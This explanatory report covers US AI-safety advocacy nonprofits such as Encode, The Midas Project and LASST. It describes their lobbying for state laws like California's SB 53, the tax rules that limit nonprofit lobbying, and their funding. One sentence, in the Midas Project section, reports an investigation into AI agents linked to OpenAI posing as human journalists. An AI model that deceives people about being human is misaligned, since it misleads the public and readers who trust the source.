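# Public-interest and whistleblower advocacy organisations in AI policy: how they are funded, organised and used to influence AI companies and state law

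## The organisations and the setting they work in

A few small nonprofit organisations in the United States try to influence the companies that build the most powerful AI systems and the laws that govern them. They back bills in state legislatures, compare what companies do with what they promised, file arguments in court, press state officials to act and help employees who want to report a danger. Encode, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) are among the most active. All three are tiny compared with the companies they deal with. Encode, for example, listed ten people in August 2026.

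### Frontier developers and their promises

The organisations mainly target frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer, so a company covered by one state's statute may not be covered by a statute elsewhere.

Until 2026, US frontier developers mostly followed rules on catastrophic risk that they had written themselves. A company would publish a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, and release each new model with a system card, a document reporting the tests it had run and the safeguards it had added. The company could usually drop or reinterpret a promise with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

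*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company is following its published framework, and the state can take action if it isn't. The companies still decide most of what goes into the frameworks, which makes the law look weak.

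### Why so much of the rulemaking happens in the states

State law matters here mostly because Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, noted in 2026 that federal efforts on frontier safety had so far yielded no wins. It covered the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The draft borrowed its transparency rules from the state laws and added regular outside audits. For three years, it would also preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

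The executive branch has acted case by case without waiting for Congress. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no set threshold for when to try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. President Trump later signed an executive order creating a framework for evaluating frontier models, which was also voluntary.

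Congress has not set binding safety rules for the companies training the largest models, but it has passed narrower AI laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made deepfake pornography a federal crime, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that launching a nuclear weapon must always require positive human action by the President. Encode counts both among its wins.

Encode's second reason to work in the states was speed. Its *Our values and priorities* describes the group's work on SB 53 as a bet that states could move faster than Washington, and that a law in California, home to the biggest technology companies, would prompt others. The bet was not an obvious one at the time, because no US state had regulated frontier AI and Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious California bill that Encode also backed. New York and Illinois have since passed their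 own laws.

It is unclear how much those laws change. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, acknowledged in a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily before SB 53. She sees the main gain as regulatory capacity, which could let a few well-resourced states act quickly if the federal government does not. This is still a hope, since no state has yet done so. Illinois offers somewhat better evidence that one state law makes the next one stronger. Industry lobbyists got an outside-audit requirement removed from the California bill, and Encode lobbied to include it in the Illinois one. As Transformer noted, however, the Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

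### What a nonprofit can do that others cannot

A nonprofit cannot vote on a bill, fine a company or run a government investigation. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, supervises charities, enforces consumer and AI law, and can subpoena companies. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its advertising, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and many other subjects (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). California's attorney general issued a subpoena that autumn after several incidents involving the company's models (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). When The Midas Project concluded in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, it could publish its analysis and talk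 to reporters. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, and it was up to the state to decide who was right and whether to seek a penalty.

Money is no advantage either. Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to AI regulation, has raised $125 million. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

Legislators can make law only in their own state, but an advocacy group can take an idea that failed in one state to another, as Encode did when it took audits from California to Illinois. California also lets outside groups sponsor a bill, which means formally backing it and working with the legislator who carries it, known as the author. Advocacy groups don't have to run for re-election, so they can spend their time introducing people who would not otherwise meet. Revanur's allies against federal preemption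 include family-first conservatives, mothers who lost children after they used AI companions, and actors and singers worried about voice cloning.

A watchdog can criticise conduct that is legal, and can do so within days, whereas a regulator needs a statute to act on. A watchdog can also put an argument before the judge in a lawsuit it is not a party to, by filing an amicus brief.

Someone at a frontier AI developer who notices something odd may not know whether it is dangerous, and may be reluctant to ask a manager or alert the government. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) lets them anonymously ask independent experts, without disclosing confidential information. The company cannot easily offer this, since its own experts are not independent of it. If the person is still worried after getting an answer, they may become a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or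 danger to managers, authorities or the public.

### Encode

Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in 2020, when she was 15. It began as a network of student volunteers. She told Qureshi that volunteers' energy proved hard to turn into results, so the group switched to uniting organisations and people who already had a stake in AI policy.

Encode's paid staff stayed very small for years. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, counted three full-time employees in October 2025. Encode's website listed ten people in August 2026. Some of them may not be full-time, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the staff has grown. Seven of the ten work in Washington, with one each in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. Revanur is president, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors, and Nathan Calvin, a Stanford-trained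 lawyer, is general counsel. Calvin also leads Encode's state policy work, according to its staff biographies.

Encode's three stated priorities are preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing extreme concentration of power. This range helps it build coalitions, because a parents' group can join a campaign against preemption without caring about rogue AI. But the goals that attract the most allies could crowd out the others. Revanur says Encode keeps clear internal limits on what it will trade away.

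### The Midas Project

Tyler Johnston came to AI from animal welfare. He had worked at The Humane League, which campaigns against the mistreatment of farm animals, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes his October 2025 reply to an OpenAI executive, in which he wrote that his group, Midas, had formed 19 months earlier. That implies a founding date of about March 2024.

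Johnston explained his reasoning in The Midas Project's launch post. He argued that AI companies are racing each other, so even the cautious ones cut corners, and that consumers say they worry about AI risk but have no good way to act on the worry through what they buy. He thought regulation was the best answer but was coming too slowly. Animal-welfare groups had faced a similar problem with eggs. They got nearly all the large US food companies to promise to go cage-free by threatening to expose those that fell short of what customers expected. Johnston admitted it was an open question whether the companies would keep the promise. He wanted to do the same with AI safety policies, picking out laggards and asking them to catch up with the rest of the industry. This was a more modest demand than a halt to AI development, although Johnston was also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which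 campaigns for a pause.

Midas first targeted Cognition, a startup selling an autonomous coding agent called Devin. The company had published no safety policy that Midas could find. Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that Cognition built on other companies' models, so pressure on it missed the main source of danger. Johnston largely agreed, but he had picked a small company because a new group needed a campaign it could win. The other objection was that AI companies probably care less than restaurants do about their public image and more about losing employees or attracting regulation. Johnston answered that animal campaigners had done best against foodservice providers, which sell to hospitals and universities and not directly to the public.

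The Midas Project's campaign asked Cognition for a risk evaluation, but Cognition released an acceptable use policy instead. In a funding appeal in late 2024, The Midas Project acknowledged that it had no strong record of changing how companies govern themselves, and that its work might turn AI company staff against safety concerns.

Midas has since focused more on investigating the frontier developers, especially OpenAI. In June 2025, it and another watchdog, The Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*, a report on broken promises, safety compromises and conflicts of interest at the company. Midas also publishes investigations in its outlet, Model Republic. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* covered one of them. Work like this can reach reporters, officials and the companies' employees, who are arguably the audiences the second objector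 had in mind.

Johnston was still the only employee of Midas in October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). By then, Midas was advertising for a program manager, a research specialist to lead investigations and a communications lead, with applications due by mid-November. At least one person has joined since. Woodhouse writes in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* that he now makes YouTube videos for the group.

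### LASST

LASST is a small legal advocacy practice based in New York. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded it in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for people considering the practice's help. Its lawyers include senior counsel Ben Rashkovich, who previously worked on technology enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*.

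LASST says it uses US courts and public advocacy to reduce catastrophic risks from both advanced AI and biotechnology. It has organised virologists and epidemiologists to file amicus briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19. Much of its AI work consists of finding and reading documents that few others read, including court rulings that might set precedents, public records it has requested and corporate filings. In one search of corporate filings, it found that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. LASST says xAI had told at least one court otherwise. The group also runs a fund that pays whistleblowers' legal expenses.

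### Who does what

Six other groups recur in this report. Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit that develops and promotes AI safety bills, co-sponsored SB 53. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, co-sponsored SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. The other sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. AIWI focuses on employees of frontier developers. Psst.org gives technology workers access to legal help and a secure place to deposit information, and The Signals Network supports whistleblowers in many industries.

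The table shows each group's main activities.

| Group | Lobbying | Monitoring | Litigation | Whistleblower support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | State and federal bills | | Amicus briefs | |
| The Midas Project | | Company promises and conduct | | |
| LASST | | Corporate filings, court rulings | Amicus briefs | Legal advice and grants |
| Secure AI Project | State bills | | | |
| Economic Security California Action | California bills | | | |
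| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | State and federal bills | | | |
| AIWI | | | | Expert opinions, referrals |
| Psst.org | | | | Secure deposit, legal help |
| The Signals Network | | | | Legal and practical help |

These roles are informal, and the groups often work on the same case. LASST helped Encode write its amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Both then helped lead Not For Private Gain, a coalition that lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the same restructuring. The groups' monitoring of companies also overlaps. In February 2026, OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim that its GPT-5.3-Codex release had violated SB 53, and Encode's Calvin publicly disputed the company's defence (Fortune, 2026).

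### Timeline, 2020 to December 2026

- **2020:** Revanur founds Encode Justice.
- **2024:** Johnston founds The Midas Project and Whitmer founds LASST.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **June 2025:** Midas and The Tech Oversight Project release *The OpenAI Files*.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate strips a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI has a subpoena served on Johnston.
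- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **October 2025:** The number of OpenAI's nonprofit critics reporting subpoenas reaches at least seven, by the count in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **Spring 2026:** The trial in Musk's suit against OpenAI opens.
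- **June 2026:** Forty-two attorneys general subpoena OpenAI.
- **Summer 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315.
- **September 2026:** Midas accuses OpenAI of violating SB 53 with several releases, including GPT-6 Astra.
- **Autumn 2026:** California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI.

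## Legal forms, tax rules and the limits on lobbying

Under US tax law, a nonprofit can receive tax-deductible gifts only if it limits its lobbying and stays out of elections, so a group that wants to lobby freely or give money to candidates has to do without them.

### Charities and social welfare organisations

Advocacy groups mostly choose between two legal forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and a 501(c)(4) organisation is a social welfare nonprofit. Neither pays income tax on donations.

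| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Deductible | Not deductible |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose |
| Elections | No support for or opposition to candidates | Some, as long as it is not the main activity |
| Large donors' names | Go to the tax authorities but not the public | Go to neither |

The tax deduction for donors makes fundraising easier for charities. A donor with a marginal tax rate of 32% can save up to $3,200 on a $10,000 gift to a charity, but nothing on the same gift to a 501(c)(4).

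In return, charities must stay out of election campaigns entirely. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) contrasts this ban with the rules for other kinds of nonprofit, which allow some campaign work. A charity such as The Midas Project can investigate a politician's ties to AI companies, but it can't tell readers to vote against that politician.

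Neither legal form requires an organisation to name its donors publicly. Charities report their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but the public copy of the return leaves out the names. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) hasn't had to send the IRS the names, although it must keep them in its records.

### What counts as lobbying

The IRS defines direct lobbying as trying to influence a legislature by contacting its members, their staff or officials who help formulate legislation. Grass-roots lobbying means trying to change what the public thinks about legislation and encouraging people to act.

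Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021), a fact sheet for charities, breaks these definitions into parts. A message is direct lobbying only if it goes to a legislator and expresses a view about specific legislation. To count as grass-roots lobbying, a message has to go to the public, express such a view and include a call to action. A message that lacks one of these parts usually isn't lobbying.

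Suppose a charity wants a state to require audits of AI companies. If its lawyer asks a senator to vote for an audit bill, that is direct lobbying. If the charity pays for an advert that gives the senator's phone number and asks people to call, that is grass-roots lobbying. An article that praises the bill but doesn't ask readers to do anything is neither kind of lobbying. "Specific legislation" includes concrete proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so if the charity sponsors the bill, the hours it spends drafting text with a legislator also count as lobbying.

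Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, a charity's paid mass-media advert about a highly publicised bill can be presumed to be grass-roots lobbying, even without a call to action, if it runs in the two weeks before a vote. The charity can rebut this presumption by showing otherwise.

Charities can do a lot of policy work that doesn't count as lobbying. One important exception covers nonpartisan analysis, which may take a firm position for or against a bill if it gives readers enough of the facts to form their own opinion. The charity can't send the analysis only to people on one side or directly urge readers to contact legislators. Alliance for Justice's *Being a Player* describes the other exceptions. For example, a charity may give technical advice when a legislative committee asks for it in writing, and may defend itself against a bill that threatens its powers or tax status.

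Lobbying limits apply to attempts to influence legislation, so a charity can spend as much as it likes on lawsuits and amicus briefs. The cost of preparing Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), from Musk's case against OpenAI, wouldn't count as lobbying for any kind of nonprofit, and neither would a petition asking an attorney general to enforce charity law. Asking the same attorney general to help write a bill could count, and urging a governor to sign one does.

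The limits on lobbying therefore matter far more to groups that sponsor bills than to watchdogs and litigators. A charity could legally do an unlimited amount of most of the work that Midas and LASST do.

### How much a charity may lobby

Unless a charity chooses otherwise, it must follow a 1934 rule that "no substantial part" of its activities may be attempts to influence legislation. The statute doesn't define "substantial", and Political Law Briefing (2026) calls the test vague. A charity can't know its exact limit in advance, and the IRS can consider all the circumstances, including unpaid work.

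A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption, and the IRS can then charge it 5% of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption may owe another 5%. A charity that loses its status this way can't simply become a 501(c)(4).

Congress added a clearer alternative in 1976, the expenditure test in section 501(h) of the tax code. Most charities can opt in by filing Form 5768, as Bolder Advocacy's *Maximize Your Lobbying Limit* explains, but churches and private foundations can't. The test sets a limit in dollars, so only spending counts, which helps groups with many volunteers. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile on a conservative-run site about advocacy groups, describes weekend phone banks that the group's advocacy team organised. Even if such calls were lobbying, the volunteers' time would not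 count toward a charity's limit, though staff time and phone bills would.

The allowance depends on a charity's exempt-purpose spending. Such spending includes nearly everything the charity spends in a year except investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates, which fall as spending rises. The table applies these rates to two charities.

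| Exempt-purpose spending | Rate | Charity spending $600,000 | Charity spending $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $0 | $50,000 |
| The rest | 5% | $0 | $75,000 |
| **Total lobbying allowance** | | **$115,000** | **$300,000** |
| Most that can go on grass-roots lobbying | 25% of allowance | $28,750 | $75,000 |

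The grass-roots limit is part of the total. A charity could spend the whole $115,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than $28,750 of it on adverts asking the public to call their senators.

The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit is about 19% for the one spending $600,000 and 10% for the one spending $3 million. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when its spending hits $17 million, according to a table from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Charities above that size may prefer the vague test.

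Inflation has tightened the limits over time. The Treasury's worked example, which FindLaw reproduces, includes a charity that spent $600,000 in 1981. Its allowance was $115,000, the same as it would be today.

In the same example, the charity spent $420,000 on lobbying over four years against total allowances of $355,000, exceeding its limit in three of those years. A charity owes a 25% tax on the excess, which here would be $16,250 on $65,000. It loses its exemption only if its lobbying over a four-year period normally exceeds 150% of its allowance. This charity's lobbying came to 118%, so it would pay the tax and keep its exemption. A small overspend is much less dangerous under this test than under the vague one.

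### Paired organisations, fiscal sponsors and foundations

A group that wants both deductible gifts and unlimited lobbying can set up two organisations. The charity pays for research, education and litigation, and its 501(c)(4) partner does most of the lobbying and any election work. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are one such pair. Partners often share staff and offices, but they need separate accounts, and the 501(c)(4) has to pay its share of the costs. Otherwise, the charity would be using deductible gifts to subsidise politics. The charity can also make grants to its partner, but none of that money can go to election campaigns, and it may count towards the charity's lobbying limit unless the charity restricts the grant to other work.

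New groups often start with fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit receives and manages money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own, usually for a fee. This lets the project start work quickly. If the sponsor is a charity, donors can deduct their gifts, but the project's lobbying counts towards the sponsor's limit. The sponsor is also legally responsible for how the project uses the money. The project can therefore lobby only as much as its sponsor allows.

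Private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules than other charities. They face a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying, so they generally avoid it. They can still support charities that lobby. The IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990) contains the detailed regulations for foundations and for charities using the expenditure test. A foundation may give a charity general support as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. It may also fund a particular project, up to the amount budgeted for work other than lobbying. If a project costs $200,000, including $40,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $160,000.

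A foundation can also fund a 501(c)(4), but it has to vet the group, restrict the grant to charitable work other than lobbying, collect reports on how the group spent the money and tell the IRS about the grant. This extra paperwork is one reason foundations prefer charities.

A foundation listed among a lobbying group's supporters did not necessarily pay for the lobbying. But a grant that pays for the group's research can free up other money for its lobbyists. The law controls what a foundation's own money pays for but has much less control over these indirect effects.

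### What the public can see, and when

The main public record of a nonprofit's finances is Form 990, an annual return to the IRS. According to *Mid-market Foundation*, an entry in ProPublica's database of returns, organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ. Those that bring in less than $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard, which contains no accounts.

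A full return shows a group's revenue, spending, assets and payments to its officers. Charities report their lobbying spending on an attachment, Schedule C, which also shows whether they have opted into the expenditure test. Private foundations have to list the grants they make in their own returns, so these show some of a group's donors. A fiscally sponsored project's money is harder to trace because the sponsor usually includes it in its own totals.

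The returns are also slow to appear. A group that uses the calendar year has until the following May to file and can extend that to November, and the IRS then needs time to publish the return. Epoch, an AI research nonprofit, signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, according to Siviq, a site that republishes filings, when the earliest spending it covered was almost two years old. As of December 2026, full accounts for 2025 are only starting to appear, and the cost of the 2026 campaigns for state laws may not be public until late 2027.

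Lobbying reports come out much sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* describes the federal rules. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby federal officials directly must register their paid lobbyists and report on their work once their spending passes a threshold. These reports are quarterly and name the bills lobbied on. States have separate systems with their own definitions and thresholds, according to WeConservePA's *Lobbying Rules and 501(c)(3) Organizations*, so a nonprofit can be well within its federal tax limit and still break a state's registration law.

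### The groups' legal status and accounts

LASST is a 501(c)(3) charity. *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, its page on the donation site Every.org, gives its employer identification number as 99-1345705. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and*, a summary of the group's 2024 return, lists revenue of about $756,000 and assets of about $668,000. It also lists total expenses of $0, which can't be right because it shows $30,000 in pay for one of LASST's three officers. LASST was new that year, so if it started with nothing, it must have spent at least about $88,000, the difference between its revenue and its assets. Under the expenditure test, spending that amount would have allowed about $17,600 of lobbying.

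The Midas Project is also a 501(c)(3) charity, with the EIN 99-2326977, according to Beaton's *Join Kay to support The Midas Project*, a supporter's fundraising page. Its Form 990 figures don't appear to be online. The best available substitute is an old comment on *Tyler Johnston*, its founder's profile on the funding site Manifund. Johnston wrote that Midas had about $50,000 in the bank, plus pending grants, and could last about a year at its size then. If it was spending around $50,000 a year, its lobbying allowance under the expenditure test would have been $10,000. Midas has hired since, so its budget is probably larger now.

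A German association, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, hosts the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). The US categories don't describe this kind of association, and people looking for AIWI's accounts would have to start with its German host rather than Form 990.

Encode's status is the hardest to establish. As of October 2023, InfluenceWatch described Encode Justice as a fiscal project of Future Incubator, a programme that sponsors and advises youth activist groups. Two other advocacy organisations, March On and Future Coalition, ran the programme jointly. Longterm Wiki's *Encode Justice* lists the group both as a 501(c)(4) and as a Future Incubator project, without dates. The page most likely combines an old arrangement with a newer one.

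Encode now lobbies through Encode AI Corporation. The corporation's federal lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025 lists an office in Washington, Gandhi and Billen as its lobbyists, and $50,000 in spending on subjects ranging from deepfakes to a Pentagon programme on AI reliability (Encode AI, 2025). The report doesn't give the corporation's tax status. congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a secondary source that draws on lobbying filings, lists it as a 501(c)(4).

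Better evidence comes from Utah. Encode AI gave $10,000 to a state legislator's campaign in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). A charity can't legally do that, while a 501(c)(4) can if state law allows it. The lobbying figures point the same way, though more weakly. If Encode spent $50,000 on federal lobbying every quarter, it would spend $200,000 a year. A charity would need a budget of about $1.25 million to have an allowance that large, and state lobbying would come on top. (The comparison is rough, because the lobbying law and the tax code define lobbying differently.)

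Encode AI Corporation is therefore very probably a 501(c)(4). An IRS letter recognising its status, or a Form 990, would show for certain, but neither seems to be available online. Without a Form 990, its revenue and total spending are also unknown. The corporation registered as a federal lobbyist only in March 2025, so its returns may not have been published yet.

It is also unclear whether Encode has a charitable partner or still uses a fiscal sponsor for some of its work. Encode's website names several foundations among its supporters but doesn't say which legal entity receives their money. The foundations could be giving to the 501(c)(4) under the stricter grant rules, or to a charity that supports Encode's research and education. Donors would have to ask which entity will receive their gift to know whether it is deductible.

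## Who funds them, and the disputes over that money

Nonprofits don't have to name their donors publicly, so most of what outsiders know about the funding of Encode, The Midas Project and LASST comes from the groups themselves or from funders that publish their grants. The most useful record is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, which gives the donor, recipient and amount of each grant. It includes all three groups and at least four others in the same field.

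### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises applications and evaluations, and wealthy donors supply the money. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. His donations also funded, through another nonprofit, the grant of about $2 million that started the Fund in 2019. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also gave in the main 2026 round. The Fund expects that round to distribute $63.64 million, more than double the top of its original estimate.

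An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first asks for a speculation grant, a quick payment made before the full evaluation. Tallinn or one of the Fund's advisers picks the people who approve these grants. The Fund says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. A full round takes six to eight months.

A panel of recommenders then assesses the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a panel of twelve, with six on a Main Track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. Each recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with an extra dollar. The estimate usually falls as the grant grows, because the first $50,000 might pay for a lawyer the group badly needs and the next $50,000 for something less urgent. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far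 to defer to each recommender. The Fund's software uses both sets of figures to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the results. He can also support a group the process turned down.

This method favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone mildly likes. For example, $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 grant in 2025 came from the Freedom Track, which is focused on ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and only $12,000 came from the six recommenders on the Main Track. One or two enthusiastic recommenders may therefore have produced the largest grant to Encode whose amount is public. The recommenders change from round to round, so Encode can't count on the same enthusiasm next time.

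Speculation grants are paid early and count towards the final amount. Encode's was $234,000, which left $282,000 to come. If a speculation grant exceeds the final recommendation, the group keeps all of it. Secure AI Project therefore kept its $520,000 grant, although the panel later recommended only $383,000.

Part of a grant may be a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if the group raises money from other people. The group chooses a deadline and how much the donor pays for each outside dollar, from $0.25 to $4. LASST's 2025 grant included a pledge of up to $50,000, matched one to one, so LASST had to raise $50,000 elsewhere by 31 March 2026 to get the full amount. Groups that accept matching are rated higher in the evaluation, because the software counts the outside money as part of the grant's effect. The Fund hopes that matching will bring in new donors and make groups more independent.

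### The grants on record

The table shows the grants the Fund has recommended since 2024, some of which may not have been made. A dash doesn't mean the Fund rejected a group, because its lists don't show who applied.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | $278,000 | $100,000, plus up to $50,000 in matching | $840,000, plus up to $172,000 in matching |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | – |
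| The Midas Project | $31,000 | – | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | $520,000 | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2,621,000 | $772,000 | – |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | – | – |
| AIWI | – | $251,000 | – |
| Psst.org | – | – | $243,000, plus up to $51,000 in matching |

The Action Fund's 2024 figure includes $1 million from the Fund's Initiative Committee, which works outside the main rounds. AIWI is listed under its earlier name, OAISIS.

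Secondary sources put LASST's 2025 grant at $150,000, but that was the maximum, and only $100,000 was certain. The 2026 grant includes $553,000 from Moskovitz and $287,000 from Tallinn before any matching. Together, these exceed LASST's total 2024 revenue of about $756,000. LASST's 2026 accounts won't be public for some time, but unless its other income has grown just as quickly, it now depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tallinn.

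The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entries for Encode help to date a change in Encode's legal structure. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the March On Foundation as the recipient of the money for Encode Justice, which is consistent with the fiscal sponsorship that InfluenceWatch described in 2023. A year later, the recipient is Encode AI Corporation itself. The Fund lists the corporation in a column headed "Receiving Charity", but this is weak evidence that it is a 501(c)(3) charity, because the same column includes the Center for AI Policy, which was a 501(c)(4).

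Encode isn't on the 2026 list so far. It might not have applied, the recommenders might have passed it over, or the Fund might not have posted the entry yet. But Encode kept hiring, and $516,000 wouldn't pay a staff of ten for long, so it very probably has other large donors.

### Encode's other funders

Encode names seven institutional supporters: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the Heising-Simons Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan Markle set up. These are only examples, so other institutions may have given too. Encode also mentions individual donors without naming them. It doesn't say how much any supporter gave or when.

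Encode's funders have changed as it has moved from student activism to lobbying. In October 2023, InfluenceWatch listed them as Omidyar Network (the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar), America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individuals. Revanur told Politico that year that Omidyar's philanthropies were Encode's main source of money, according to the Washington Examiner. Encode does not currently name Omidyar Network as a supporter. Its three AI-focused funders are all recent additions: the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the youth technology fund.

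### Why Midas found money harder to raise

The Midas Project began with less than $25,000 and some volunteers. When Johnston appealed for money on Manifund in late 2024, he had roughly $50,000, which covered his salary and very little else. His largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about a fifth of the base amount he had requested. He didn't know why the Fund hadn't given more, and he was trying to raise the remaining $119,000.

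The extra money would have paid for a co-founder or programme director first, then a full-time campaigner, then professional help with the website. Johnston thought even $30,000 would let him hire a second person. He also said he would rather close Midas than run it indefinitely at its existing size, because companies would take a campaign seriously only once it was big enough to threaten their reputations.

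Funders had told him that some institutions found such adversarial work hard to support because it brought legal and reputational risk. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because LASST's work is also adversarial and the same panel recommended nearly nine times as much for it. Timing probably hurt Midas too. It had only just received the tax exemption that most large foundations require, and Johnston admitted that its first campaign had a weak record.

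The Fund's lists include no later grants to Midas. Midas was advertising three jobs by the autumn of 2025, so it had either found money elsewhere or expected to. A supporter's fundraiser on the donation site Every.org had raised a small amount for Midas and LASST, $490 from five people.

### Which gifts they refuse

Encode doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leadership. It also reserves the right to decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its editorial independence, or appear to.

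| Possible donor | Encode | The Midas Project |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Company outside the technology industry | Refuses | May accept |
| Foreign government | Refuses | No specific rule |
| Chief executive of a frontier developer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ordinary employee of a frontier developer | May accept | May accept |
| Outside investor in a frontier developer | May accept | May accept |
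| Foundation whose donor owns AI shares | May accept | May accept |

Encode and Midas could both accept a donation from an engineer at OpenAI. There is a good case for allowing this, because some of the people who most want stricter rules work at AI companies. But employees often hold valuable shares, so a gift could be large and come from someone with a strong interest in how a company fares. Many big employers also match their staff's donations. Encode's ban on corporate money would seem to cover matched donations, while Midas's rule mentions only "direct" corporate contributions from the companies it monitors.

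Investors are a more immediate problem. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Neither man is an executive there, so Encode's rule allows it to take Tallinn's money. The grant lists don't show what either man owns now. If they still hold shares, groups that would never take money from Anthropic are partly funded by people who gain when it does well. The company these groups criticise most is OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

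There is no sign that either donor asked for this focus, and it has other explanations. OpenAI was restructuring a charity, which gave lawyers and attorneys general something to challenge. Encode's state laws also bind Anthropic. Still, the gift rules don't address the conflict. The groups could publish their largest donors' stakes in AI companies.

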